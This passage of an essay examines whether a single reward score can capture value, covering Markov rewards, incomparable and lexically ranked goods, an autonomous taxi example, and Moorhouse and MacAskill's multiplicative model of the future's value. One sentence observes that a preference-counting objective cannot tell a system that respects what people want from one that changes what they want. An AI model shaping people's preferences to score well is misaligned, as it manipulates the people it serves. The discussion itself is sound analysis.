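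A Markov reward requires a fifth condition. In its simplest form, the condition is that adding the same event to the start of two histories must not change how much better one is than the other. A more general form lets the difference shrink, but not reverse. Chisholm's preference for variety reverses it, since the music becomes the better choice after a painting. Organic unities are therefore an objection to giving each step a reward that ignores what came before, but not to scoring whole histories with one number.

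### Goods that resist a single scale

Many researchers hope to avoid writing a list of goods. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes, much work on AI safety treats people's preferences as a target that a system can infer from behaviour or feedback and then optimise. If people care about friendship, their preferences should reflect this even if no designer thinks of it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic in this way. *Constructive Alignment* adds that people form some of their preferences while using the system. An objective that counts only satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects what people want from one that changes what they want. Designers therefore face Griffin's question about which desires count, and they can't answer it just by collecting more data about preferences.

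Preferences may also be incomplete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can express only goals without incomparability or incommensurability. If a policy that gives a society more liberty is incomparable to, or on a par with, one that gives it more equality, a numerical score can't represent this, because it has to rank one policy higher or treat the two as equal.

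This may matter less than it seems. On Rabinowicz's model, a system that followed just one permissible ordering would still never choose an outcome when a better one was available, and it would avoid sequences of choices that leave people needlessly worse off. But it would never choose outcomes that rank highest only on other reasonable orderings, which is a real drawback if it acts for many people who weigh liberty and equality differently.

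Lexical rankings pose a stronger challenge to using a single score. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its designers put safety strictly first. A fast, safe journey is better than a slow, safe one, and both are better than a crash. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast journey and the crash to be exactly as good as the slow journey. No gamble meets this requirement, because the slow journey is better than any gamble that risks a crash but worse than a fast journey with no such risk.

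In 1953 Hausner showed how to represent value with several numbers instead of one by giving up continuity, which allows lexical rankings. But strict priority has the same trouble with small risks as other lexical views. If safety always came first, a taxi would probably never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk.

A more practical objective sets a limit on danger and maximises speed within that limit. This can violate independence, as an example with three options and invented scores shows.

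| | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | −1 |
| Side road | 1 | 0 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 1 |

If expected safety must be at least zero, the taxi should take the side road. Now suppose that it tosses a coin and stays parked on heads. Taking the direct route on tails gives an expected speed of 5 and an expected safety of 0, which just meets the limit. Taking the side road on tails gives an expected speed of 0.5. Under this objective, the direct route is now the better choice, although neither route has changed. It is hard to see why a chance of staying parked should make the direct route acceptable.

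Examples like this are a good reason to prefer a single score. Using one doesn't commit designers to a single basic good, as Moore's pluralism showed. Objectives with several scores can express more tasks, but Bowling and colleagues note that they do so by violating at least one of the conditions. Someone who thinks that goods are incomparable, or that safety comes first, will reject that condition rather than adopt a single score.

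### The future as a product of factors

On the website, overall value was a sum. If it were the product of the four goods, the even division would be worth 625 and the state with the highest score would be worth nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of humanity's future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. They set the value of extinction at zero and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one we could feasibly achieve.

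Forethought's *Better Futures*, which includes the essay, gives an example in which six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. In a more general version, five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected product is about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand scores above roughly 0.48, and about 1.5 per cent reach half that score.

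If we average the same five factors instead of multiplying them, about 69 per cent of futures reach half of what the best one in a thousand achieves. The pessimism therefore comes almost entirely from the multiplication. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying by pointing out that chronic pain or severe depression can leave someone far from the best life even if everything else is going well. But a sum could also explain how one problem does such great damage, if the problem is bad enough.

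The expected value also depends on whether the factors are independent. In a discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, Moorhouse observes that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without raising the average of any single factor. If all five always had the same value, the expected product would rise from about 0.03 to about 0.17. A society that is good at correcting its mistakes might get many things right together.

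Carl Shulman objects in the same discussion that if value depends on very many factors, fixing one still leaves the others wrong. Raising the future's value from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the best possible is a tenfold improvement, but still leaves the future almost worthless by comparison. Shulman thinks preventing disasters in worlds that would otherwise go very well is more important. MacAskill replies that the objection holds if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five, and that people could also improve several factors at once.

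Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't rely on multiplication. If value grows in proportion to the resources we use well, a mostly great future must use nearly all the resources within reach for almost exactly the best purpose. A limit on how much value good things can add makes this target easier to reach. But if there is a separate, equal limit for bad things, using even one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of those resources badly could be enough to miss it. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a tiny change in the balance between vast amounts of each could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

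A narrow target can still be likely to be reached if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people try to build them. But people who aim at the best future may be unsure which theory of value is correct, and combining theories again raises the problem of finding a common scale.

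Suppose we give equal credence to three theories, one that puts no upper limit on value and two that do, and set the best feasible future at 1 on each. A happy, free society confined to our solar system is worth 0.0001 on the unlimited theory and 0.8 on each of the other two. Its average value is about 0.53, so it is as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. But if we set the best future at 1,000 on the unlimited theory and keep it at 1 on the other two, a chance of about 0.2 per cent is as good as that society. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the more plausible ways of setting the scale give the unlimited theory more influence, but they draw no firm conclusion about which scale is right.
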